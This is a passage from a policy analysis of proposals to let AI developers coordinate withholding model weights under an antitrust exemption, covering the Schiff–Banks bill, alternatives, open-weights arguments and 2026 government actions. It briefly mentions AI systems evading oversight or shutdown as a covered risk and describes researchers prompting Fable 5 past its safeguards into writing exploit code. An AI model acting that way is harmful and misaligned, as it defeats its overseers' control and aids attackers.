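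This precedent supports an exemption for sharing information better than one for withholding weights. Just Security concedes that the 2015 act may not have changed much about what was lawful, and that its main benefit was certainty. But an agreement to withhold weights would quite possibly be illegal today, so Congress would be permitting something new.

Much of the evidence also comes from companies that would benefit from an exemption, or from employees speaking off the record. The Just Security article is not neutral either, because it was written by people who advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill through the Law Reform Institute, which supports the bill. The article acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating. An exemption would address the lawyers' objection but not the rivalries.

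### A bridge until Congress passes a mandate

Even someone who prefers a mandate might want an exemption first. Felstead calls a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds the cleanest solution, but wrote in June that it was also the least likely in the near term. By September 29, Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not introduce one before the election.

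An exemption is much easier to put into effect than a mandate. The Schiff–Banks bill is nine pages long, creates no agency and doesn't require officials to write a test. It has no delayed start date, so developers could rely on it as soon as it became law. They could then try out a capability threshold and a testing procedure that officials might later adopt or reject.

However, the bill doesn't say when the exemption would end. The exemption would therefore continue after a mandate took effect, even though developers would no longer need it to withhold weights that the law barred them from releasing. If Congress wanted the exemption to be temporary, it could add a clause ending it once binding federal standards were in force.

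### What the Schiff–Banks bill would permit

Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate as S. 5105 on July 23, 2026. Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, led a House companion, H.R. 9914. It has nine co-sponsors, five of them Republicans, according to FYI's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

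The exemption covers only conduct aimed at a "covered artificial intelligence security risk." The bill lists six kinds:

- theft, distillation or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
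- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system;
- self-improvement by AI that creates a substantial risk of any of the above;
- vulnerability to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The item on weapons fits an agreement about weights most naturally. The bill sets no minimum level of harm, so the signatories would choose their own capability threshold. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, sets a minimum of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

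Read literally, the item on control could allow developers to agree never to publish any weights. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer restrict access to the model or shut it down, however harmless the model is. A court might well read the item more narrowly, because it concerns something that the AI has the potential to do and gives deceptive and evasive activity as examples.

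Section 3 of the bill contains two exemptions. Paragraph (a)(1) lets companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. Paragraph (a)(2) lets them "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce covered risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. A promise not to publish weights is a limit on release, and the bill sets no maximum length for such a promise.

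The bill also uses the 2015 cybersecurity act's definition of antitrust law, which includes state antitrust law as long as it is consistent with federal law. This would give developers some protection against state attorneys general, whom federal guidance cannot bind.

### Notice without approval

Before withholding anything, the companies must send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The notice must describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The department keeps the notice confidential.

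The companies do not need the department's approval or a reply, and the bill imposes no waiting period. If officials object to the agreement, they have to go to court to stop it.

The notice must come before the restriction, but it doesn't have to come before the negotiations. If developers discuss a joint limit and give up without ever sending a notice, they may not be able to rely on paragraph (a)(2) in a lawsuit over the talks. Paragraph (a)(1) might still protect what they told each other about the danger. A careful lawyer would probably send a notice before the first meeting.

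### Proving the purpose

An agreement qualifies only if its "exclusive purpose" is to reduce covered risks, though the bill allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve other purposes. It doesn't specify how much is insubstantial.

This test depends on the companies' motives rather than the agreement's effect on the market. An agreement could therefore raise the price of access to AI considerably and still qualify, as long as the signatories weren't seeking the higher price. In practice, motive and effect will be hard to separate, because a company that sells access to a model benefits when free copies of rival models disappear, and its managers will know this when they sign.

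The exemption is an affirmative defense, so the companies have to prove it. A company must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that it acted in good faith and exclusively for the purpose the bill describes. A plaintiff can sue without first disproving the defense, and the companies would usually have to hand over internal emails and let the plaintiff's lawyers question their executives before a court decided whether the exemption applied.

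The burden of proof is, as supporters say, a serious protection against abuse, but it also preserves some of the uncertainty that the bill is meant to remove. A general counsel who now worries about whether a court would accept safety as a justification would instead worry that a sales manager's email might suggest a commercial motive. The bill also leaves unclear whether the other signatories would lose their exemption if one had such a motive.

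### Price-fixing, boycotts and injunctions

The bill states that paragraph (a)(1), on sharing information, does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price information. It has no matching clause for agreements that limit release, although those are more likely to harm competition.

A price-fixing agreement would still be unlikely to pass the purpose test. Boycotts are a bigger problem, because companies might jointly refuse to deal with a reckless developer for genuine safety reasons. A court could infer from the omission that Congress meant to allow such boycotts.

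The omission is probably deliberate, because an earlier version had it too. When Latta proposed the exemption on June 18 in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), his bar on price-fixing and boycotts also covered only the exchange of information.

The two versions differ more over the government's power to intervene. Latta's amendment required companies to notify the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission. Companies lost the exemption if either one determined that they were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts." The July bill removes the commission's role and allows the attorney general to obtain an injunction against an agreement only if the companies have failed to prove their defense or the attorney general shows that the agreement is reasonably likely to increase covered security risks overall.

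Harm to competition alone is therefore no longer a ground for stopping an agreement. Suppose an agreement slightly reduces the risk of a cyberattack and costs businesses $10 billion a year in higher prices. If the signatories prove their purpose, the attorney general cannot stop them because of that cost. The second ground could still matter for weights, because security researchers also use open models. The attorney general might argue that an agreement took more help away from defenders than from attackers.

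Latta's amendment also protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate "strategies" for limiting release. The July bill expressly protects agreements to limit release, which makes it much more useful to developers who want a promise they can rely on.

### The route through the defense bill

The sponsors have also tried to attach the exemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets US defense policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the act is attractive because it is one of the few bills Congress treats as essential to pass every year, and because the previous year's version contained nearly two dozen AI provisions.

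Latta was apparently trying to add the exemption to the House version with his June amendment. The Senate Armed Services Committee had sent its own defense bill to the floor on June 15. No section title in that text, which appears in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), mentions an antitrust exemption. But Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow one in the legislation earlier in the year. The exemption may have been under another heading, or senators may have agreed on it outside the committee's text.

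The full House had passed its defense bill by mid-October. Cooper and Burke (2026) compared it with the Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Congress had not passed a final bill by November 17, when Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged members to pass one without adding measures that would hurt the AI chip industry. The exemption had therefore not become law through the defense bill by that date. FYI lists no action on the separate Senate bill since its introduction.

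### A weaker exemption and a more closely supervised one

The Schiff–Banks bill would give developers more protection than the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research but not agreements to limit output. Felstead proposes extending that act to cover limits that companies can link to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered vulnerability. The process would be transparent, temporary and open to review. Just Security questions whether the act suits fast-moving security work, because researchers often need to cooperate without first drawing up a formal contract. This objection applies less to model weights, because an agreement to withhold them would need a contract anyway.

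Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 offers companies as much protection as the Schiff–Banks bill, but with far more government supervision. The president, or an official acting for him, must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defense or preparedness. The government can then invite companies to draw up a voluntary agreement. The agreement takes effect only if the sponsoring official approves it and the attorney general finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve its purpose. Federal officials attend the companies' meetings. Companies facing antitrust claims can defend themselves by proving that they followed the agreement, unless they acted in order to violate antitrust law.

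Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is still in force. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, but section 708 is exempt from the expiry date. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 for an agreement with medical equipment suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

| | Research venture statute | Schiff–Banks bill | Section 708 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement to withhold weights** | Excluded | Covered | Arguably covered |
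| **Protection** | Rule of reason, actual damages only | Full defense | Full defense |
| **Government's role** | Receives notice | Receives notice | Invites, approves and supervises |
| **Life of an agreement** | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Five years, renewable |

Companies have mostly used section 708 to supply needed goods, such as ships or medical masks. An agreement to withhold a product would be unusual. But the act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the government could argue that keeping a powerful hacking tool out of circulation qualifies. If that argument is right, officials could begin an agreement on weights without a new statute. Developers could not begin one by themselves, and they would have to let officials attend their meetings.

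### Designs for a coordinated pause

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out the most developed design for an agreement between AI companies. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses, and the other developers stop work only on similar models. They all resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety conditions.

Developers might pause voluntarily, sign a contract with each other, or each sign a contract with a shared auditor who runs the tests and triggers the pause. Alternatively, the government might require them all to test and pause. The Schiff–Banks bill would matter only for the two options that rely on contracts.

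An agreement to limit the release of weights can be easier to monitor than a pause on training, because a company could hide a training run inside a data center but not a public release. Signatories would see a breach almost at once, although the weights would already be public.

### A sample agreement

Suppose four developers, all of which sell access to their models, adopt the following terms and use a shared auditor.

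| Term | What the four developers agree |
|---|---|
| **Trigger** | With the safeguards removed, the auditor finds that a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, beyond what public sources and existing open-weight models offer. |
| **Restriction** | Nobody publishes the weights of that model, or of any model that does as well on the same test. Everyone may keep selling access. |
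| **Verification** | Each developer gives the auditor its model before publishing the weights. The auditor tells the others only whether the model passed. |
| **Exit** | The restriction ends after 12 months unless the auditor repeats the finding, and at once if equally dangerous weights become public elsewhere. A developer may leave on 90 days' notice but must keep withholding models that have already failed. |
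| **Penalty** | A developer that breaks the agreement pays the others a fixed sum, and any of them can ask a court to block the release. |

The penalty need not be large. In the earlier payoff table, any penalty above 2 deters a breach, and a developer loses 5 if its rival breaks the promise. The two developers could therefore set damages at 3 in their agreement. A court would have little reason to reject that sum as excessive, because it is less than the victim's loss. This works only because the release in this example does so much harm to the rival, and not just to third parties.

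An exemption would protect developers from antitrust liability and help make the penalty for breaking the agreement enforceable. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract whose central promise violates antitrust law. Without an exemption, a developer could break its promise by publishing the weights, then argue in court that the agreement was illegal from the start.

Most of the sample agreement easily meets the bill's requirements. Help with a biological weapon is a covered risk, and withholding weights limits release. The developers would have to take some care with the notice, because it must detail a specific risk and no model will have failed yet when they sign. They could send one notice on signing and another whenever a model fails. Since they don't need approval, the later notices would hardly delay them.

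The purpose test is harder. It helps the developers that an outside auditor applies the trigger, that harmless models can still circulate, and that the restriction ends when it no longer protects anyone. But all four developers sell access to the models whose free versions they are withholding. If one executive had described the agreement in emails as a way to get rid of competition from free models, a court might find that this purpose was more than insubstantial, and the ordinary antitrust rules would then apply. If 500 customers each had the $1.8 million claim from the earlier example, they could recover $900 million for each year of the agreement.

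A joint promise not to raise the price of access would be a form of price-fixing, even if it kept prices low and the developers meant it to show that they weren't seeking higher prices. Each developer would do better to set its prices alone and offer vetted researchers access to the withheld model on its own terms.

Now suppose three large cloud companies join the developers' agreement, and all the signatories promise not to host weights that fail the auditor's test, even if an outsider made them. The exemption covers agreements that limit the release of "artificial intelligence," and the bill does not require it to be the signatories' own. A small developer that never signed could find that the biggest American hosts had agreed to refuse its weights. It could sue over the boycott, but the bill's express bar on boycotts would not help it, because that bar applies only to the exchange of information.

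## The case for neither

Many people oppose an antitrust exemption because a few large companies might use it to shut out smaller ones. Most of these opponents want AI developers to cooperate on safety but think existing antitrust law allows enough cooperation. Some also want strict new laws. A separate group opposes any general limit on publishing weights, whether Congress imposes it or companies agree on it.

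### Officials who distrust the request

In early September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development and an antitrust exemption that would let rivals slow down together. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, responded at Georgetown University on September 15. Without naming Anthropic, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He argued that the regulations would protect the leading companies from challengers by creating barriers to entry. An exemption would presumably make this worse by letting the protected companies stop competing with each other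 too.

Ferguson stressed that this was his personal opinion and President Trump sets the government's AI policy. But Law360 reports that the administration has also called the companies' request "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to keep rivals out. Another senior US official was more open to cooperation. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, this official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

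Two Republican senators attacked the idea on the same day as Ferguson, according to a Politico report that Mark (2026) reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*. Ted Cruz of Texas accused AI executives of using talk of catastrophe to lock in a monopoly. He said they should stop if they really thought they were about to destroy the world. Josh Hawley of Missouri said he would never agree to let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together."

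Neither senator argued for leaving AI companies alone. Cruz was negotiating the Senate bill that would have let the government block unsafe models. Hawley called for new AI regulation at a September 30 hearing, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also promised a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Not all Senate Republicans share Cruz and Hawley's view of the exemption, since Jim Banks is one of its two lead sponsors.

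Some Democrats distrust the industry just as much. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and urges Congress to help regulate AI.

### What antitrust experts would do instead

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. It published their answers on November 17 in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would be enough. The Chamber did not name the respondents or count their votes, so the survey is better evidence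 of their reasons than of how widely other experts agree.

The respondents gave different reasons. One thought major developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to keep people safe, and wanted the government to regulate AI in advance. Another accepted that fear of lawsuits might discourage some useful cooperation without an exemption, but thought the problem too small to justify a special law. A third pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Several doubted that Congress could write a good exemption, because technology might soon make it obsolete and short-term politics might shape it. At least one respondent was open to an exemption, and thought explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would put companies on a slippery slope.

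Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading American antitrust scholar, offers a more detailed alternative in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026). He argues that companies cannot be trusted to agree on the right amount of innovation, because they would choose the most profitable amount, which is almost certainly much less than the best amount for society. But he also thinks legislation is too political and too slow to keep up with AI. He would prefer a standard-setting organization, a body that writes technical requirements for an industry, sometimes with government participation. The United States has about 600 private ones, covering everything from building materials to medical devices.

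Courts normally judge genuine standard-setting under the rule of reason, so a challenger has to show that the organization has market power and that its standard limits competition on price or quality. Hovenkamp's main example is *Eliason*, in which a manufacturer sued after the National Sanitation Foundation rejected its design for a commercial refrigerator. The court upheld the rejection because the manufacturer had not shown either discrimination in the approval process or conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable."

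Under Hovenkamp's approach, members of a standards body could agree not to deploy or use a product the body had identified as unsafe. For model weights, this would be much like an industry agreement to withhold them, but without an antitrust exemption. The body might specify how to test a model with its safeguards removed, and its members might promise not to release the weights of any model that failed.

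The comparison with refrigerators is limited because a manufacturer that fails a safety standard can usually fix its design and try again, while an AI developer may not be able to. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data might fix a model, but nobody knows whether this would work for skill at hacking. If no highly capable open-weight model could pass, the standard would in effect ban publishing such models. A plaintiff could then argue that the standard limits price competition, since it removes the free alternative to paid access. Hovenkamp notes that a body covering a whole industry usually has the market power that a plaintiff must prove. If the plaintiff also proved harm to competition, *Professional Engineers* would make it hard for the developers to defend the standard on safety grounds alone.

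Standards bodies can also fall under the control of companies that profit from excluding a product. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a vote of the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model building codes, with supporters who voted against plastic tubing regardless of its merits. The association later reversed itself under the threat of antitrust liability, and plastic tubing is now in wide use. A standards body for weights would face a similar danger if its members sold access to models and voted on whether other developers' free models were safe. Antitrust law gives the excluded developer a remedy, which Hovenkamp's plan keeps.

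### What official guidance can protect

Companies that want reassurance under existing law can consult general guidelines or ask about a specific plan. The Justice Department answers with a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge the proposed conduct. The Federal Trade Commission issues similar advisory opinions. ProMarket notes that most requests for business review letters involve joint ventures or plans to share business information. It suggests that the coalition formed around Anthropic's Mythos model to improve cyber defenses use this process to avoid becoming a front for a cartel.

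Suppose the four developers in the earlier sample agreement describe their plan to the Justice Department, and the department replies by letter that it does not intend to sue. As long as they follow the plan, a federal case is unlikely. If they add a restriction they never described, the letter does not cover it. The developers' customers or a state attorney general could still sue, and a judge might find the department's reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

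The department might also find it hard to approve the agreement. One of the Chamber's respondents warned that agencies lack both the authority and the expertise to excuse harm to competition because of some other benefit, and that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids doing so. On this view, officials could approve the agreement only if they concluded that it did little harm to competition or helped it.

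Guidance is more useful for cooperation that is probably legal already, such as sharing test results or developing common safety tests. Companies are often held back by uncertainty about the law, and a clear example in official guidelines could be enough to satisfy their lawyers. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. He describes several existing options with different degrees of protection and oversight.

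The agencies can also change guidance much more easily than Congress can change a statute. The Chamber's respondent saw this as an advantage because guidance can keep up with technology. But it is a drawback for a developer deciding whether to sign a lasting agreement, because the agencies can withdraw guidance at any time, as they did with their 2000 guidelines.

In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened a public inquiry into replacing those guidelines. Felstead reported in June that several respondents asked for protection for safety cooperation among AI companies. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, asked the agencies for more certainty about four kinds of AI collaboration: research ventures, shared infrastructure, information-sharing, and work on standards and safety testing. Well before Amodei called for an exemption, Anthropic had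 also asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November, which suggests the agencies had not yet settled the question.

### Sharing the danger and deciding alone

Companies can also hold safety talks without agreeing on what to do afterward. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. They propose their own structure for safety talks as a stopgap until "real leadership arrives in Washington." The main legal risk in such talks is that a warning about a danger turns into a joint decision about how to respond. A cautious company might want an independent chair and a lawyer in the room, and might refuse to discuss prices or release dates. Each company would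 then decide for itself what to do with its weights.

Sharing test results could lead developers to withhold their weights without a mandate or a contract. In the earlier payoff table, a developer that releases alone takes 3 from its rival and suffers 2 in damage, for a net gain of 1. Suppose both developers conclude from shared test results that the damage to each would be 4 from one release and 6 from two. Releasing alone now leaves a developer with −1, compared with 0 if both withhold, so neither has a reason to release first. But if A expects B to release, A still does better by releasing too, because it gets −6 instead of −7. Both developers can therefore withhold without a contract if each trusts the other to do the same. If that trust is weak, a contract would help, but existing law makes one risky.

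Liability could make restraint more attractive. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies do not need immunity to share safety information. She wants to strengthen existing law and add new safety laws. Lawsuits over dangerous products made cars safer and forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. Investors avoid companies that face large claims, so the threat of liability can stop a dangerous product before anyone builds it. In the payoff table, expected liability would add to *p*, the penalty for releasing.

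Liability is weaker protection against a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Imagine that a company worth $5 billion wants to publish a model with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most the $5 billion it is worth, so its expected liability is $50 million. It might publish if it expected to earn $100 million from the release. Victims would also have to persuade a court that the developer was responsible for what a stranger did with the weights.

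Teachout thinks collusion would weaken liability further, because the largest companies could form a cartel that escapes the usual pressure. She also wants state attorneys general and private plaintiffs to keep their power to sue, so that an industry cannot escape the law entirely by capturing the federal government. Supporters of an exemption see these same lawsuits as the main problem with relying on guidance. The two sides disagree partly about whether to trust the companies and the Justice Department or a large number of independent plaintiffs to tell a real safety agreement from a cartel.

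### The argument for open weights

People who oppose general limits on open weights think that publishing weights does a great deal of good, and that a restriction could destroy that good whether it came from Congress or from an industry agreement.

One benefit of releasing weights is competition. Free weights limit what sellers can charge for paid access, which helps even customers who never download them. A start-up can also build a product on open weights without worrying that its supplier will raise prices or become a competitor. Europe's top antitrust enforcer goes further and sees competition in AI as a way to reduce risk, according to the headline of the Law360 article. That argument works well for risks that customers can see and avoid, such as an unreliable product, but less well for a biological weapon, whose victims may not be customers.

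Open weights also let security researchers study a model's internal workings, repeat one another's experiments and test new safeguards without asking the developer for access. A hospital or bank can use a model to search its own software for flaws without sending confidential code to an AI company. When a developer gives a powerful hacking model only to trusted partners, everyone else has to wait for help. ProMarket describes critics who think the secrecy around Mythos was a marketing gimmick and that big technology companies use security as a pretext for keeping models closed. They may be right about the motive in some cases, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer profits from the secrecy around it.

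Another argument is that limiting the release of weights could concentrate political power. If a few companies control all of the most capable models, they can decide who may use them and for what, and can cut off a customer at any time. A government could also pressure those companies much more easily than it could pressure thousands of people running their own copies. Competition would not solve this problem, because four companies might compete fiercely on price and still all obey the same government order to cut off journalists or opposition parties.

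Opponents of limits also worry about China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Hovenkamp writes that President Trump resists restraints on AI development because he fears they would weaken the United States against China, and the same fear applies to limits on releasing weights. If American developers stopped publishing weights, people who wanted an open model would have more reason to build on a Chinese one. Chinese developers would then gain influence over the software and technical standards built around those models, and the United States might gain little safety. This argument is stronger against restricting all capable models than against withholding the few that could help someone build a weapon.

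### Narrower limits and slower releases

Anthropic and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, both publicly opposed blanket bans on open-weight models in July 2026. Nvidia has a commercial interest in openness, because people who run their own models need chips. Anthropic has less to gain, since it sells access to models whose weights it keeps private. But a company can oppose a blanket ban and still want to stop the release of a particular model, so both positions are compatible with a limit based on a capability threshold.

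The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has proposed a safe harbor, a rule that protects companies from legal liability if they meet certain conditions. A safe harbor can encourage developers to publish model weights by telling them in advance what they have to do. Its effect on dangerous models depends on the conditions. If a developer only has to publish a report about its model, it could qualify even if the report was alarming. If it has to show that the model stays below a capability threshold even without its safeguards, a dangerous model would not qualify, though the developer could still publish it without the protection.

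Thinking Machines, an American AI company, has set out a staged path to release. In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model step by step and looks for problems along the way. It might first sell access from its own servers, then give the weights to a small group of vetted researchers, and only then publish them. The developer can easily reverse the first step. The second is riskier because a researcher could leak the weights, but it lets outsiders test what happens when someone removes the safeguards and retrains the model, as a criminal would.

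Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous ability that its developer has missed, and each of the two early stages has an independent 50% chance of revealing it. The stages then reduce the chance that the developer unknowingly publishes a dangerous model from 10% to 2.5%. This helps only if the developer is willing to cancel the release when it finds a problem. If only one developer follows the stages, it may also lose users to a rival that publishes at once, which is the problem that agreements and mandates are meant to solve.

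The benefits of open models don't mean that every model is safe to publish. Suppose developers have 100 models, and publishing each would bring $1 billion in benefits. Publishing one of them would also carry a 5% chance of a $500 billion disaster, an expected loss of $25 billion. Publishing all 100 would be better than publishing none, with an expected net benefit of $75 billion, but withholding only the dangerous one would raise that to $99 billion.

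Supporters of open weights can reply that nobody knows in advance which model is dangerous. If a test flagged it along with 19 harmless models, withholding all 20 would still be worthwhile, because it would give up $20 billion in benefits to avoid the $25 billion expected loss. If the test flagged 40 models, withholding them would give up $40 billion, and society would be better off publishing all 40.

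## Speed and technical expertise

Withholding weights would do less harm if tests flagged fewer harmless models. Supporters of an industry agreement think developers can run better tests than officials can, and can act on the results sooner. Their claim about speed doesn't distinguish the time it takes to set up a restriction, by passing a law, signing an order or negotiating a contract, from the time it takes to apply it to a particular model. For example, a law might take two years to pass but then let officials stop a release in an afternoon.

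### What the executive branch did without a statute

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the government was unprepared for the model's hacking ability. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes a hastily assembled White House task force and an impromptu meeting with the heads of banks. Weeks after the release, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model.

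In late May, the White House was ready to respond with an executive order and had invited top AI executives, but it abruptly postponed the order, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). President Trump signed a nearly identical one on June 2. The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm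 BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The White House had finished the framework by August 3, about two months after the order, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to it, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it.

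The framework is poorly suited to model weights. The order covers only hacking, so a model that helped someone make a biological virus could fall outside it. The 30-day period ends with a release to trusted partners, a step that a developer can skip by publishing its weights to everyone at once. The order does not authorize any mandatory license or preclearance, but it left intact agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

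### Why two models went offline

On June 12, Anthropic switched off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, whether they lived abroad or in the United States. The ban took effect immediately and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody, though the government had not ordered a complete shutdown. Officials may still have wanted one. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

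Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners with fewer. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. The government let a group of US organizations return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

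This account comes from a company defending its own product. If it is accurate, officials acted quickly but perhaps on the wrong model, taking three days to stop it over an ability that was already widely available and another 18 to reverse the decision.

Three days would also have been too slow for published weights, because people around the world would have had copies before the order arrived.

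### How OpenAI launched GPT-5.6

OpenAI involved the government earlier, showing officials GPT-5.6 for about a month before releasing it on June 26. OpenAI says it limited the release at the government's request. Only about 20 companies got access, and the government approved each one. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected such severe limits. OpenAI objected to making the process permanent, saying it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

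The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI models, then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public launch came on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch.

It is unclear whether the government gave formal permission. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source describes a "green light," but a White House official insists that companies alone decide when to release their models. CyberScoop reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written a week earlier that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI had certainly seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks before, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls served as an implicit threat to every other developer.

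The GPT-5.6 launch is a more useful precedent for weight releases than the export controls, because officials tested the model before most people could use it. They could review weights in a similar way before publication, but only if the developer agreed to wait or a threat persuaded it to.

### The television exemption

Congress has tried an antitrust exemption and then a mandate once before, to reduce violence on television. Broadcasters had shared a code of conduct until antitrust law ended it, and by the late 1980s even discussing new guidelines together seemed illegal. The Senate passed an exemption on May 31, 1989. The House passed its own version on August 1 by 399 votes to 18, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FIRST OFF* (1989).

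Despite that margin, the exemption did not become law until December 1, 1990, 16 months after the House vote. For three years, it let networks, stations, producers and cable companies develop voluntary guidelines together. The text in Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017) excludes any joint action that results in a boycott.

ABC, CBS and NBC published joint standards in December 1992, two years into their three-year antitrust exemption. The standards disallowed gratuitous and excessive violence, but each network still judged its own programs and faced no penalty for violations. The Association of Independent Television Stations (INTV) did not adopt its guidelines and parental advisories until June 1993.

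These efforts did not satisfy Congress, which in February 1996 required new television sets to contain a V-chip, a device that lets parents block programs according to their ratings. The mandate was also slow. Congress left the industry to write the ratings, which appeared in 1997, and regulators did not require the chip in all new sets of 13 inches or more until January 2000. According to a statutory note on govinfo, Congress also wanted the industry to tell viewers about the development of affordable blocking technology, so legislators evidently knew that the product was not ready.

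Neither the networks' standards nor the V-chip clearly worked. The National Television Violence Study, a large mid-1990s research project, found violence in about 60% of programs in each of three seasons after the networks adopted their standards. Without a comparable figure from before 1992, nobody can say whether the standards made a difference. In a 2004 Kaiser Family Foundation survey, only 15% of parents said they had ever used the V-chip.

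The case is evidence against expecting quick results from an exemption. The networks issued their standards 40 months after the House vote. Open-weight models currently trail the best closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, according to the British estimate mentioned earlier. If AI developers negotiated for only as long as the last 24 of those 40 months, open models would have time to close that gap at least three times.

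But the analogy is weak in several ways. Television executives had little reason to hurry, because critics in Congress had pushed the exemption on them, while AI companies are asking for one. The networks also had to agree on taste, which is harder to put in a contract than a promise not to publish a file. A network that misjudged one episode could tone down the next, so a loose, unenforced standard did limited damage. And the V-chip gave viewers a filter, much like the filters that users of open weights can remove, but never stopped anyone from broadcasting violence, so its poor results are weak evidence about a law that prevents publication.

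### Setting up each route and using it

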